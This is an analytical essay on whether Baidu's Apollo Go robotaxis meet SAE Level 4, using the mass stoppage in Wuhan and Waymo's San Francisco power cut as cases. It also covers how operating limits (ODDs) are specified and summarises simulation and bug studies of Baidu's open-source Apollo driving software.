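But the caption to the Level 4 diagram contradicts this. It describes a catastrophic event, such as a complete power failure, followed by "the system achieving a minimal risk condition", with dashed lines representing the failure mitigation strategy. According to the text a few lines earlier, a system in that state cannot achieve a minimal risk condition. The caption to the Level 3 diagram is consistent with the text and gives "stop-in-lane" as an example of failure mitigation. In an argument about Wuhan, the same two pages could therefore be cited both for and against calling a dead stop in traffic a minimal risk condition.

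### The argument that the cars did what Level 4 requires

If the connection to Baidu's servers failed and the cars were designed to stop when this happened, then about 100 cars detected a problem, slowed down, stopped and switched on their hazard lights without a driver. They were stable and stationary, and SAE explicitly allows a stop in the travel path. The freeway example does not set a requirement.

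A cautious engineer might also prefer an immediate stop to a lane change. If the car's software cannot identify a fault, it may be unable to determine whether its map, its position or its view of the next lane is reliable. Crossing two lanes of fast traffic on bad information could kill someone, while a stationary car with its lights flashing is at least predictable.

The long waits don't count against Level 4 either, because a car that has reached a minimal risk condition may stay there until somebody collects it. J3016 does not cover customer service, though Baidu's was poor and passengers had a miserable evening.

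Even if some of the stops were unsafe, the system would still count as Level 4 under the design-intent rule in section 8.2, as long as the cause was a defect, such as a software error, and not the design itself.

### The argument that an expressway lane was not a safe stop

A minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but at least some of these stops led to crashes. If about 100 cars stopped and other vehicles hit at least two of them, a crude estimate of the collision risk is at least one in 50 per stop. Stopping in the lane would have been safer only if moving to the roadside carried an even higher risk. That might be true for a car that had lost its driving computer, but it is hard to believe for one that had lost contact with its servers and still had working cameras, lidar and brakes.

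Lu's car is the most awkward case for Baidu. It stood on the elevated road for a long time, then left the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so it could still move and had somewhere better to go. Speaking generally, Zhu told Jiemian News that affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside and not stop in active lanes.

What moved the car also matters. If a remote driver steered it off the carriageway, a human brought it to safety, as a fallback-ready user would at Level 3. If an employee only authorised the ADS to continue, that was remote assistance, but the car had still waited for it in a dangerous place. If the connection came back at that moment, a human may not have been involved in the driving. It is unclear from Lu's account which of these happened.

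A Level 4 claim covers the whole ODD, and Apollo Go's territory in Wuhan included the expressways. Baidu therefore could not justify the label by replying that most of its cars may have stopped in better places. That reply would apply only to cars such as one that turns a corner and halts on a quiet street, where the passenger can get out and walk home. Such a car is arguably in a minimal risk condition.

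This argument is the stronger one for cars that stopped in live expressway lanes while their driving systems still worked. SAE allows stops in the lane, but the choice depends on the road and the failure, and a lost connection on an elevated expressway is close to the worst case for stopping there. Only Baidu and the investigators know whether the cars' driving systems did still work.

### How the cause affects the level

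The same stationary car could be Level 4 or not, depending on what stopped it and what its engineers had intended.

| What stopped the car | Type of stop | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The connection failed, and the design was to stop in the lane | Fallback by the ADS | 4 only if the stop was a minimal risk condition |
| The connection failed, and a software error prevented the car from pulling over as designed | Fallback that went wrong | 4, with a defect |
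| A shared fault disabled the ADS itself | Failure mitigation strategy | 4 if such faults are rare and catastrophic |
| The design was to wait in danger for a remote driver | Fallback by a human | 3 |

The insider who spoke to The Paper presented the halt as a deliberate safety strategy. That may be worse for the Level 4 claim than a software error, even though it sounds better. An error would not change the design intent, but a deliberate choice to stop on expressways is part of it, so the label depends entirely on whether such a stop is a minimal risk condition.

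Baidu could avoid that question by calling the halt a failure mitigation strategy, but it would then have to say that the failure disabled the driving system in about 100 cars at once, and that failures of this kind are rare and catastrophic. A lost connection does not fit that description well, because phones lose their signal every day and Baidu itself now lists communication interruptions as a known risk. If losing the connection did disable the driving system, the cars depended on the servers far more than most passengers would have guessed.

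The table's remaining row describes the case that concerned Smith. The stoppage makes that case more plausible, because the cars stopped in dangerous places and the people who might have moved them were overwhelmed or out of contact. The stoppage does not prove that the design relied on those people. China's draft safety standard would rule out such a design by requiring a car to stop safely by itself when communications fail, but the drafters finished it only in June.

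### Smith's missing floor

Before the Wuhan stoppage, Smith wrote in his comparison of Baidu and Waymo that the concept of a minimal risk condition had become "rather hopelessly confused". The concept was originally modeled on stopping on the shoulder.

Smith returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco. He writes that he has been pushing for four years to add a floor to the concept in J3016, a minimum that every such stop must meet whatever the circumstances. The floor could, for example, bar a car that can still drive from making such a stop in a live expressway lane. Lu's car would have failed that test, and there would be much less to argue about.

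SAE has reason not to set a minimum standard for a safe stop, since one would be hard to write for everything from a campus shuttle to a motorway lorry. In a tunnel with no shoulder, or with a burst tyre, stopping in the lane may be the best that any driver could manage. But without a minimum standard, a company can say that almost any stationary car has reached a minimal risk condition, and this weakens the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, which depends on that term.

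Smith also warned that SAE might rename the minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition". That would be a worse term, because "minimal" at least leads readers to ask whether the car could have done better, whereas even a small reduction in risk counts as mitigation. SAE's new descriptor for Level 4 includes the phrase "to mitigate risk", which is consistent with the change Smith disliked.

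### Cars that depend on a server

If a lost connection stopped the cars, then Apollo Go is, in SAE's terms, cooperative and not autonomous. A cooperative system can still be Level 4, because "cooperative" is not a level. A car might rely on a server for its routes, map updates and permission to carry passengers, as long as it can drive itself to a safe stop when it loses the connection. If an Apollo Go car can brake but can't change lanes without the connection, its fallback also depends on the connection, and the Level 4 claim is doubtful.

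Because robotaxis depend on shared servers, cities also have to prepare for many of them stopping at once. Human-driven cars break down one at a time, and a tow truck can deal with each. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns, and that nobody had a clear plan for one. Wang quotes an analyst who wanted companies to reconsider the backups in the car, the server and the link between them, as well as how to get passengers out.

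The March stoppage should not have come as a surprise. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had the same problem in San Francisco in 2022. Its cars lost contact with the company's servers at least four times in about two months, and nearly 60 did so on 28 June alone, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired. With no safety drivers on board, the cars could not move for long periods. In Wuhan itself, several Apollo Go cars stalled and held up traffic in July 2024, according to FintecDaily. The March stoppage was larger, and much of it took place on faster roads.

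### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's stoppage of December 2025 began differently from Baidu's, though the two are often compared. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026, Fortune) reports that a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. The article's figure of 800 to 1,000 cars is the size of the fleet, not the number that stalled. Waymo's cars could not cope with a failure of the city's equipment, whereas the Wuhan stoppage had no such outside cause and seems to have come from a fault somewhere in Baidu's own system.

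It is less clear why Waymo's cars stayed where they were. Cheng (2026), in the state-run China Daily article *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*, attributes the halt to a built-in "minimum risk condition" that required the cars to stop in place. Smith raises another possibility, that the cars were waiting for remote assistance. If so, the jam was partly due to cars queuing for advice, and the queue was longer because so many met dark traffic lights at the same time.

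Neither explanation reflects well on Waymo's Level 4 claim. Smith says the cars appeared to stop in intersections and active lanes, and an intersection is a poor place for a car to wait even when traffic is slow. These stops should count against Waymo's Level 4 label if the Wuhan stops count against Baidu's.

The aftermath differed for the two companies. Waymo updated its cars' software, according to Gioino, and San Francisco held a hearing on 2 March. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained there that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Four weeks after the hearing, police in Wuhan were helping passengers out of Baidu's cars. Apollo Go then lost its largest Chinese market for four months.

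## What the operating limits of a Level 4 system must say

An outsider needs to know the limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD) to check a Level 4 claim. Apollo Go's ODD evidently included Wuhan's elevated expressways, because Baidu carried passengers on them in cars with no driver. It is much harder to find out how much rain or snow the ODD includes.

### Why "Level 4" needs an ODD

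Section 6 of J3016 treats the division of work between human and system as independent of the conditions in which they do it. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at any speed. SAE acknowledges that it combined the two into a single set of levels for simplicity.

The simplification is most misleading at Level 4, which covers automated parking, motorway driving, taxis confined to part of a city and airport people movers on enclosed courses. A buyer who knew only the numbers would probably rank a people mover above a Level 3 system for open roads, even though the Level 3 system is harder to build.

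An ODD may be narrow for reasons other than technology. SAE International notes that some limits come from the vehicle rather than its ADS, and adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue potential and risk management. For example, a robotaxi company might leave out a suburb because few people there would order a ride. The absence of its cars from that suburb therefore doesn't show whether they could drive there.

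SAE gives little guidance on how to describe the conditions, because the range of possible ODDs is so wide. It calls the combination of a level and an ODD a usage specification, and one of its examples is a Level 4 vehicle that operates "at low speeds in designated urban centers". This works as an illustration, but a city official would still need to know the maximum speed and which centres are designated.

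### Writing an ODD down

Other standards bodies have supplied the missing detail. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out a British specification, PAS 1883. The UK government sponsored it, and it informed the international standard ISO 34503, which ISO published as *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025. The new PAS 1883 is a guide to applying ISO 34503, and BSI (2025) says it adds examples and explains the grammar of an ODD description more fully.

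Both the 2020 specification and the ISO standard sort operating conditions into the same three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples of what a developer might specify |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that do not move | Road types, lane widths, junctions, tunnels, roadworks, zones where tall buildings block positioning signals |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity | Rain in millimetres per hour, visibility in snow, darkness, a mobile connection |
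| Dynamic elements | Traffic and the vehicle itself | Cyclists, animals, emergency vehicles, the car's own top speed |

An ODD can be a checklist or a set of sentences. Khastgir includes a checklist for the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows the vehicles only in space shared with pedestrians and similar users, not on public roads. They may run by day or night, in wind of up to 15 metres per second and rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. They can cross cracks in the surface but not potholes, and the checklist rules out ice and flooding. Snow and standing water are acceptable in "small depths only", a weak entry because it gives no depth for an examiner to check.

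A checklist is also poorly suited to conditions that depend on each other. Khastgir gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 miles per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. If one row allowed 70 and another allowed rain, the checklist would wrongly permit 70 in the rain. A written ODD can include the lower limit for rain.

Rain needs more care than most attributes because it can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A developer that specifies a rainfall rate must therefore also state the period and area over which it is averaged. On Khastgir's suggested scale, light rain is below 2.5 millimetres per hour, heavy rain starts at 7.6 and a cloudburst is anything above 100.

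Under the British specification, a developer who names a broad category accepts everything listed under it, which discourages vagueness. An ODD that allows roundabouts without further detail therefore covers mini, double and large ones, with or without traffic lights. In *How safe are driverless cars in Dubai?*, Liang Zhang, who manages Baidu's Apollo business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Kumar that Baidu had to adapt its algorithms to Dubai's traffic laws and situations. Roundabouts there follow very different rules from those in China, so an ODD that named only the type of junction, and not the country, would have missed the difference.

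ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real-world setting in which a system will have to work, and from the current operational domain, which is whatever surrounds the vehicle at the moment. Wuhan occasionally gets snow, so snow belongs to the target domain of any year-round taxi service there. If the ODD excludes snow, the developer needs a way to handle snowy days, such as keeping the cars in the depot. ISO accepts that no ODD will list everything a vehicle might meet, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

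### How a car detects the edge of its ODD

To stay within its ODD, an ADS must keep comparing current conditions with its limits. A clock is enough to check a time limit, and a route planner can keep a car inside a mapped area by never plotting a route out of it. Rain, fog and heavy traffic are harder to check, because the car must assess them from its sensors or receive data from elsewhere. Khastgir warns that ordinary weather reports need interpretation before an ADS can use them, since conditions on one street may differ from those at the weather station.

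The ADS should also act before it reaches the limit if it can. When conditions are about to change or have clearly moved out of range, Khastgir says it may start a safe stop or continue in a degraded mode, perhaps at a lower speed. A Level 3 system may ask a human to take over. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may watch for the limits for the system, so a car that stays within its ODD in testing may not yet be able to do so alone.

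A brief change in conditions does not necessarily take a feature outside its ODD. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the ADS continues by combining its other sensors, using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, it asks the user to take over. A Level 4 feature in the same situation would perform the fallback itself.

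The same can be true of sudden rain, depending on how the developer wrote the limit. Suppose an ODD allows up to 10 millimetres of rain per hour, averaged over ten minutes. Rain is falling at 2 millimetres per hour, then rises to 40 for two minutes. The average is (2 × 40 + 8 × 2)/10 = 9.6, so the car is still within its ODD. If the burst lasts three minutes, the average is (3 × 40 + 7 × 2)/10 = 13.4, and the car is outside it. If the limit used a one-minute average, the two-minute burst would also put the car outside its ODD.

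The ten-minute version is reasonable only if the car can cope with two minutes of very heavy rain. Averaging over a longer period makes stops less frequent, which is good for passengers and the traffic behind, but the developer must then ensure that the car can handle short bursts of rain much heavier than the average.

SAE's treatment of brief changes has a weakness, because it leaves the ADS to determine when a change in conditions calls for fallback. If that were the whole definition of an exit, an ADS that failed to notice a flooded road would never have left its ODD, and nobody could fault it for continuing to drive. ISO's objective boundary avoids this problem. If the ODD allows faded lines for up to 50 metres, for example, an examiner can measure the faded stretch and compare it with what the car did.

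ISO recommends testing at the boundary and on both sides of it, and requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they have covered. For the rain limit above, testing around the boundary would mean trying bursts of two and three minutes as well as a dry day and a downpour. But the standard does not set requirements for monitoring the ODD, so a company could write an excellent list of limits and still have a car that is poor at detecting them.

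### A usage specification for Apollo Go in Wuhan

Much of the public information about Apollo Go's limits comes from people who have used it. Smith, the legal scholar whose test for Level 3 depended on Baidu's remote drivers, also recorded where and how the cars drove in Wuhan in early 2025. A ride like his can show that Baidu was willing to operate in a given condition, but rarely that the system would fail in a condition he did not encounter.

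The table combines his observations with what has become known since the service began to return in August 2026. "None known" means Baidu has not made a limit for that attribute readily available to the public. It may have given one to the city or state one in its app.

| Attribute | Early 2025 | Since August 2026 | Baidu's published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | Large parts of Wuhan, including the airport but not the central business district | Rides in the economic development zone; orders also open in Caidian and Hanyang | None known as a precise boundary |
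| Roads | City streets and freeways | Mainly suburban roads; use of expressways unclear | None known |
| Speed | No more than 72 km/h where the limit was 80 | Unclear | None known |
| Hours | All day, every day | Unclear | None known |
| Rain, fog and wind | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Snow and ice | No snow during the rides | Unclear | None known |
| Other traffic | Cyclists, motorcyclists, pedestrians, officers directing traffic | Unclear | None known |
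| Pickup and drop-off | A limited number of fixed points | Unclear | Passengers choose from points in the app |
| Mobile connection | Unclear | Baidu warns customers of network faults | None known as an operating condition |

The entry for districts needs the most explanation. FintecDaily puts the Wuhan operating area at 3,000 square kilometres, which gives the size of the service before the stoppage but not its boundaries. The cars also crossed the Yangtze, according to a February 2024 DoNews headline, so the ODD must have included at least one major bridge or tunnel. Baidu has been more specific about Dubai, where Zhang named the test zones open to it and put their combined size at just over 400 square kilometres. But those zones are where the authorities allowed the cars to go, which can be more or less than the area the cars are designed for.

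Smith does not know why Baidu left out the central business district. Density alone seems an unlikely reason, because he found the service included areas that Americans would consider quite dense. The district might have had traffic that the system could not handle, or the city might have kept the cars out.

The speed figure is similarly ambiguous. At 72 kilometres per hour, the car was travelling at 90% of the posted limit. The engineers may have capped its speed because the sensors cannot detect objects far enough ahead for it to go faster, or because they wanted a cautious car. Smith also found that it kept long following distances and hesitated where many human drivers would have gone. A speed cap belongs in the ODD if the system is not designed to go faster, but a cautious driving style does not.

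The fixed pickup points look more like a technical limit. Some places nominally within the service area were nearly two kilometres from the closest point. When another vehicle blocked the exact spot, the Apollo Go car waited instead of stopping just behind it or looking for another place, and at one popular point this led to a queue of robotaxis. Some of the points were in active traffic lanes. Waymo's cars, by contrast, seemed able to choose a stopping place near almost any address. Smith could not see Baidu's software, but a system that picked its stopping places freely would rarely have needed to queue.

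If a car can stop for passengers only at prepared points, its pickups are not evidence that it can find a safe place to stop in an emergency. It might still be able to, since the two tasks may use different software.

The largest gap in Baidu's stated limits is weather. On short trips in Beijing in 2023, Smith rode in Apollo cars while there was still ice on the roads, and Baidu said publicly at the time that its automated service might be unavailable in bad weather. That warning could help passengers plan an evening, but engineers could not design a test from it because it gives neither an amount of rain nor a depth of snow. The limits in Beijing also may not have applied in Wuhan.

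The last row became important after the stoppage in March. The British specification requires a developer to classify the type of connection an ADS uses if the ADS needs one to drive safely. According to FintecDaily, Baidu's August risk notice lists hacking, power failures and network faults, but a list of risks does not establish which conditions the car requires. If the ODD includes a working connection, losing it takes the car outside the ODD, and a Level 4 car must then reach a safe stop without it. Otherwise, the car should be able to keep driving. Baidu therefore could not excuse an unsafe stop by adding connectivity to the ODD.

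An accurate map is probably another condition. FintecDaily mentions that Apollo Go suspended operation in August 2024 because of a map fault.

An outsider could use the first column to write a partial usage specification for early 2025: Level 4, within Baidu's Wuhan service area outside the central business district, on city streets and freeways, at any hour, between fixed points, with a maximum speed of at least 72 kilometres per hour. The maximum may be higher, because Smith saw only what the cars did on his trips.

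A complete version would not need to be much longer. With invented figures, it might read:

- **Place:** the roads on a dated public map, including expressways, bridges and tunnels.
- **Speed:** up to 75 km/h, or 50 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm per hour.
- **Weather:** no driving in rain above 20 mm per hour, averaged over one minute, or with snow or ice on the road.
- **Traffic:** cyclists, motorcyclists, pedestrians and police directing traffic by hand.
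- **Connection:** not needed to drive or to reach a safe stop.
- **Hours:** any.

An examiner could turn each of these lines into a test. None would disclose how the software works.

The territory is certainly smaller now than it was in early 2025, having shrunk from most kinds of road in a large city to a few suburban districts. Unnamed industry analysts quoted by FintecDaily described the August return as a limited trial on suburban commuter roads, away from the busy commercial core and the main roads, and the trial may since have shrunk to road tests in one district. Baidu may have redesigned the system for a narrower ODD, or kept the ODD and used less of it while it regained the city's trust. In J3016, only the first would change the usage specification, and the system would be Level 4 in either case.

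### Whether a narrow or private ODD is enough

One side of the dispute over ODDs holds that any honestly stated ODD is enough for Level 4, and J3016 supports this view. SAE International sets no minimum size or difficulty for an ODD, and its example of an airport shuttle would easily fail one. Narrow limits are also good engineering. A company that knows its cars cannot handle snow ought to keep them off snowy roads, and it should not lose the Level 4 label for doing so. Khastgir expects developers to start small and add conditions as the system improves.

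The opposing view is that a company can define its ODD to exclude conditions its system is known to fail in, such as the bridge without shoulders, which makes the claim to handle everything inside the ODD true almost by definition. If the ODD is also private, the company doesn't have to disclose what it excluded. After any embarrassing incident, it can say the conditions were outside the ODD, and nobody else can show otherwise.

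This objection is partly right, but it overlooks that a Level 4 system must perform the fallback when it leaves its ODD. If the ODD excludes a condition, the car doesn't have to keep driving in it, but it must still avoid a dangerous stop. If an RT6 met a cloudburst and stopped in a fast lane with a clear shoulder beside it, Baidu could not defend the Level 4 claim by saying that cloudbursts were excluded, and would have to explain why the car did not reach the shoulder.

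The same requirement limits which exclusions are useful. A company can exclude tunnels because the car can plan a route around them. It can exclude heavy rain if the car detects the rain in time and can still stop safely once it has started. Excluding pedestrians who step out against a red light would achieve nothing on an ordinary city street, because the car cannot predict when one will appear and may have half a second to perform the fallback after detecting one. To keep such an exclusion and remain Level 4, the company would have to confine the car to places where pedestrians cannot reach the road, as airport shuttle builders do.

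Outsiders can also infer part of a private ODD from the company's behaviour. A company that regularly carries paying passengers on an expressway at night with no one in the driver's seat cannot later claim that expressways, darkness or passengers were outside the design. Baidu therefore could not use the ODD to excuse the March stops on Wuhan's ring roads. Weather limits are harder to infer, because a company can stop accepting orders when it rains without announcing it. Someone could compare the times when the app stops offering cars with rainfall data, but a shortage of cars on a wet evening would look much the same.

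Claims about capability are harder to check when a company keeps its operational design domain (ODD) private. Without the ODD, a regulator cannot design a fair set of tests, and a journalist cannot tell whether a car that stopped in the rain had reached the limit of its ODD or malfunctioned well within it. The company could also remove a condition from the ODD after each failure and keep reporting that the system works throughout its ODD.

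J3016 does not require companies to publish an ODD, and they have some reason to keep it secret, since competitors could learn from a detailed one what the system cannot do. But SAE International does expect manufacturers to tell prospective users about a feature's limitations, for instance in an owner's manual. Robotaxi passengers don't get a manual, and although Baidu's app shows them pickup points and warns that things may go wrong, that is only enough information to take a ride, not to judge a Level 4 claim.

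A narrow or private ODD does not make a feature Level 3, so those who accept any honest ODD are right about the label. But the critics are right about the evidence, because outsiders cannot fully check a claim without knowing its limits. A fairly simple remedy would be for the company to publish a dated ODD before it begins service and keep old versions available when it makes changes. Anyone could then see if, for example, it excluded tunnels a week after a car had failed in one.

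ISO suggests that a city council could write its own ODD when it buys an automated transport service. Wuhan could list its ring roads, river crossings, summer downpours and occasional snow, and ask Baidu to say whether its system is designed for each one. For each condition outside the design, the city could then ask how the car detects it and where the car stops.

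## Whether Apollo's open-source software can have a level

Baidu also publishes driving software under the Apollo name, which anyone can download, change and install on a vehicle. Researchers often test it because they can read and run the whole system, which is rarely possible with the software in commercial robotaxis. Many of them describe it as Level 4. In one study, researchers ran the downloaded code in a simulator, without a taxi, backup brakes or a support centre. The abstract mentions "Baidu Apollo", "level 4" and "520 hazardous behaviors", so a reader could easily mistake the result for a finding about Apollo Go.

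### How researchers describe Apollo

That abstract comes from *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), which calls Apollo "a production-grade level 4 ADS". *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it an "industry-grade MSF-based Level-4 ADS", where MSF (multi-sensor fusion) means combining camera and lidar data. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* that Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, "achieve Level 4". Jung, Paek and Kong (2025), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, credit the same two systems with "Level 4 or higher autonomy technologies", and the only higher level is Level 5.

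Other papers describe Apollo only as industrial. *ROMAN* (2026) calls it "an industrial-grade open-source ADS", and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it "an industry-level autonomous driving stack". The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it "industry-grade" and lists it among the complete driving systems that researchers test most often. These phrases are vague, but they do not conflict with J3016, which does not define an industrial grade.

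The wording goes back at least to *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), which tested "an industrial-grade, level-4 AV software stack". Few researchers explain why they use it, but *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* gives three reasons: Apollo ranks among the top four industrial developers, people can readily install it on cars for public roads, and it has been commercialised in real services. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly gives "extensive commercialization" as a reason for choosing Apollo. Most of these reasons concern Baidu's business, and they don't establish that the version on a researcher's computer can do what the commercial cars do.

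### What the software contains

Apollo divides the driving among modules that pass information to one another. The table follows the descriptions by Jung and colleagues and by Chen, Huai and colleagues. Its information on monitoring comes from the version 10.0 notes in Baidu's *Release 11.0*, which also covers earlier versions.

| Module | Job | Apollo's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Works out where the car is | Combines corrected satellite positions, motion sensors and lidar |
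| Perception | Finds vehicles, people and traffic lights | Runs detection models on camera, lidar and radar data |
| Prediction | Estimates where other road users will go | Calculates likely paths for detected objects |
| Planning | Chooses a manoeuvre and a path | Selects a scenario, then works through its stages |
| Control | Follows the path | Calculates steering, throttle and braking |
| Maps | Supply lanes, signs and signals | Stores detailed maps prepared in advance |
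| Monitoring | Looks for faults | Checks sensors, computers, the chassis and messages between modules |

The messages travel through Cyber RT, Baidu's own communication software, which lets modules read from shared memory instead of sending copies. Using data similar to a high-end sensor's, Jung and colleagues measured a delay of 1.72 microseconds for Cyber RT, compared with about 38 milliseconds for the software they tested for Autoware, but Apollo used about 100 megabytes more memory.

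Most of the simulation studies examine the planning module. In Apollo 7.0, Kim, Han and colleagues found 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. For that right turn, the software stops the car at the line, creeps forward and then drives through the junction. Two other scenes, which stop the car in its lane or at the side of the road, resemble a Level 4 fallback. In the researchers' example, however, a person starts the emergency stop by sending a signal through the car's interface, whereas a Level 4 system would have to recognise the need for one itself.

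### What Baidu says the code is for

The clearest Level 4 statement in the release notes is for an old version, Apollo 3.0, which Baidu described as an "L4 product level solution" for vehicles driving at low speed in a closed venue. This is close to a usage specification, since it includes a level and some operating conditions. For version 5.0, Baidu wrote that vehicles could drive autonomously on complex urban roads, but asked users to test with support from its engineers and to stay off highways.

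In the notes for versions 6.0 to 9.0, Baidu warns that the models and methods are "for research purposes only" and that it does not encourage commercial use. The notes for 10.0 and 11.0 do not include this warning. Version 10.0 added more extensive fault monitoring, which Baidu says can start a minimal-risk response within a millisecond of detecting an anomaly. The built-in responses Baidu mentions are warnings, gentle braking and emergency braking, none of which takes a car out of its lane, but developers can add their own responses.

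With 11.0, Baidu turned to package delivery, street sweeping, security patrols and campus shuttles. Baidu's workflow runs from preparing the vehicle to parking it back at the depot, and includes "Anomaly Handling / Manual Takeover". A person might take over to finish the job after the vehicle has stopped safely, or because it cannot stop safely alone. Baidu doesn't say which, so the workflow would fit Level 3 as well as Level 4.

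Baidu's *Apollo Disclaimer* is much more cautious. Baidu licenses the code "strictly for testing purposes", at the user's own risk, and says the code is designed for testing on private roads or in car parks "without moving obstacles". It advises users to stay below 48 kilometres per hour, test in clear daylight and avoid heavy rain, snow and ice. A shuttle carrying passengers around a campus would almost certainly meet moving obstacles, so the disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the uses Baidu proposes for 11.0. Lawyers may have written it for an earlier version, or to cover every user regardless of experience. In either case, the disclaimer gives advice to testers and does not define the ODD of a finished vehicle.

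### How much of the code runs in Apollo Go

Nobody outside Baidu appears to know how much of the public code runs in an RT6. The shared Apollo name suggests that the public code and the RT6's software have some common origin, and Baidu encourages that impression on its Apollo website by presenting the 2017 open platform and its later commercial technology as one continuous effort.

The open platform and the RT6 may also be more closely connected. Gopal (2024), in *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0*, reported that Apollo ADFM, the AI model that drives the RT6, had improved the platform's core algorithms. But the release notes for 10.0 don't mention ADFM and instead describe camera-based detection models, improved from industry-standard ones, that process five frames a second on a single Orin computer. Baidu may have put a smaller version of ADFM into the public release, or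 used ADFM to help train other models. The shared name doesn't show that both systems run the same model.

The hardware differences are clearer. Baidu's robotaxi page, *Apollo Automotive Robot*, lists ten kinds of backup for the RT6 and a six-layer strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition. Someone who downloads Apollo gets none of the backup hardware. Some of the six-layer strategy may be in the public code, but Baidu has not published a comparison.

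Its recent work on learned driving models may be widening the gap. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reported on Apollo World, a simulator that Baidu unveiled on 3 November and already uses to test Apollo Go. Simulated cars and pedestrians react to the robotaxi's movements, and simulated camera and lidar data go back to the driving software. Liang Wang, a chief architect at Baidu, said this helps to catch problems before the company deploys end-to-end models, which are less predictable, at scale. An end-to-end model learns to go from sensor data to driving decisions without a chain of separately designed modules. (In the notes for Apollo 11.0, "end-to-end" mostly refers to the whole working day of a delivery cart or sweeper.)

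Apollo World does not appear in the notes for Apollo 11.0, and Baidu has not made clear how many of Apollo Go's cars, if any, already use an end-to-end model. If many do, the hand-written planning rules that researchers test may have little to do with how those cars drive.

### Bugs that developers had already fixed

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) published the first large study of faults in this kind of software, *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*. They collected the public development records of Apollo and Autoware up to the middle of 2019 and searched for accepted code changes with words such as "fix", "bug" or "error" in their titles or tags. Two researchers examined each change independently and settled any disagreements. They found 243 bugs in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, which they classified by root cause (13 types) and symptom (20 types).

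Some of these bugs could cause dangerous driving, such as a sudden stop at the wrong moment or a failure to stop in an emergency. Others were mistakes in a manual or prevented the software from compiling, so not all 243 Apollo bugs could cause a crash. The researchers looked only at accepted fixes, so developers had already fixed all 243.

Chen, Huai and colleagues, including two researchers from the 2020 study, extended the work to November 2023. They found 338 fixes among Apollo's 9,708 accepted changes, or about 3.5%, and 993 among Autoware's 5,391, or about 18%. Autoware is not necessarily five times as faulty, because the researchers counted only fixes confined to a single file and described with certain keywords. A project whose developers bundle several repairs together would have a lower count.

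### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can reveal faults that developers have not found. Li and colleagues controlled the cars around Apollo's car and scored each situation by the distance Apollo's car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needed to stop, so a low score meant little room for error. They then searched for manoeuvres that lowered the score, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising candidates. They found 13 crash scenarios and sorted them into five types.

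Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, noticed that this method tends to find the same crash repeatedly. They first searched for conflicts, which they defined as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. After five rounds, they took the scenario with the most conflicts and spent another five rounds adjusting the other cars' speeds to turn a conflict into a collision. For example, a car ahead of Apollo might brake harder.

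They tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, on a straight road in a virtual San Francisco with two other cars. In three runs of 1,600 search steps, the new method found 289 to 324 collisions per run, of 9 to 12 types. Li's older method averaged almost as many collisions, 302, but only five types. On the full map, with three other cars, the new method found 12 to 14 types per run. In one type, a car begins to merge into Apollo's lane and then pulls back, and Apollo's car does not slow down in time and hits it.

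A simulator can send Apollo raw sensor data, which Apollo's perception software must use to detect other cars, or it can send the cars' exact positions. Sending exact positions makes planning faults easier to isolate but leaves out perception, a major source of real-world errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not specify which method they used when they describe their set-up.

Kim, Han and colleagues also used version 7.0 in their *SafePlanner* tests, with Apollo's perception running, in a simulator called SORA-SVL. They read the planning code and identified 80 possible transitions between scenes, 30 of which they could test. They combined these with different movements by one other car to create 712 starting scenarios, which they altered repeatedly to produce 20,635 tests. A test failed if Apollo's car hit something, stayed still for too long, or did not complete its trip or emergency manoeuvre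 in time.

There were 520 failures, with 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. The causes fall into four broad groups:

| What Apollo was doing | Failures | Root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Passing or reacting to another vehicle, including every collision | 113 | 4 |
| Changing route, turning, or waiting at a junction or behind a vehicle | 244 | 6 |
| Stopping or pulling over in an emergency | 157 | 4 |
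| Reaching its destination | 6 | 1 |

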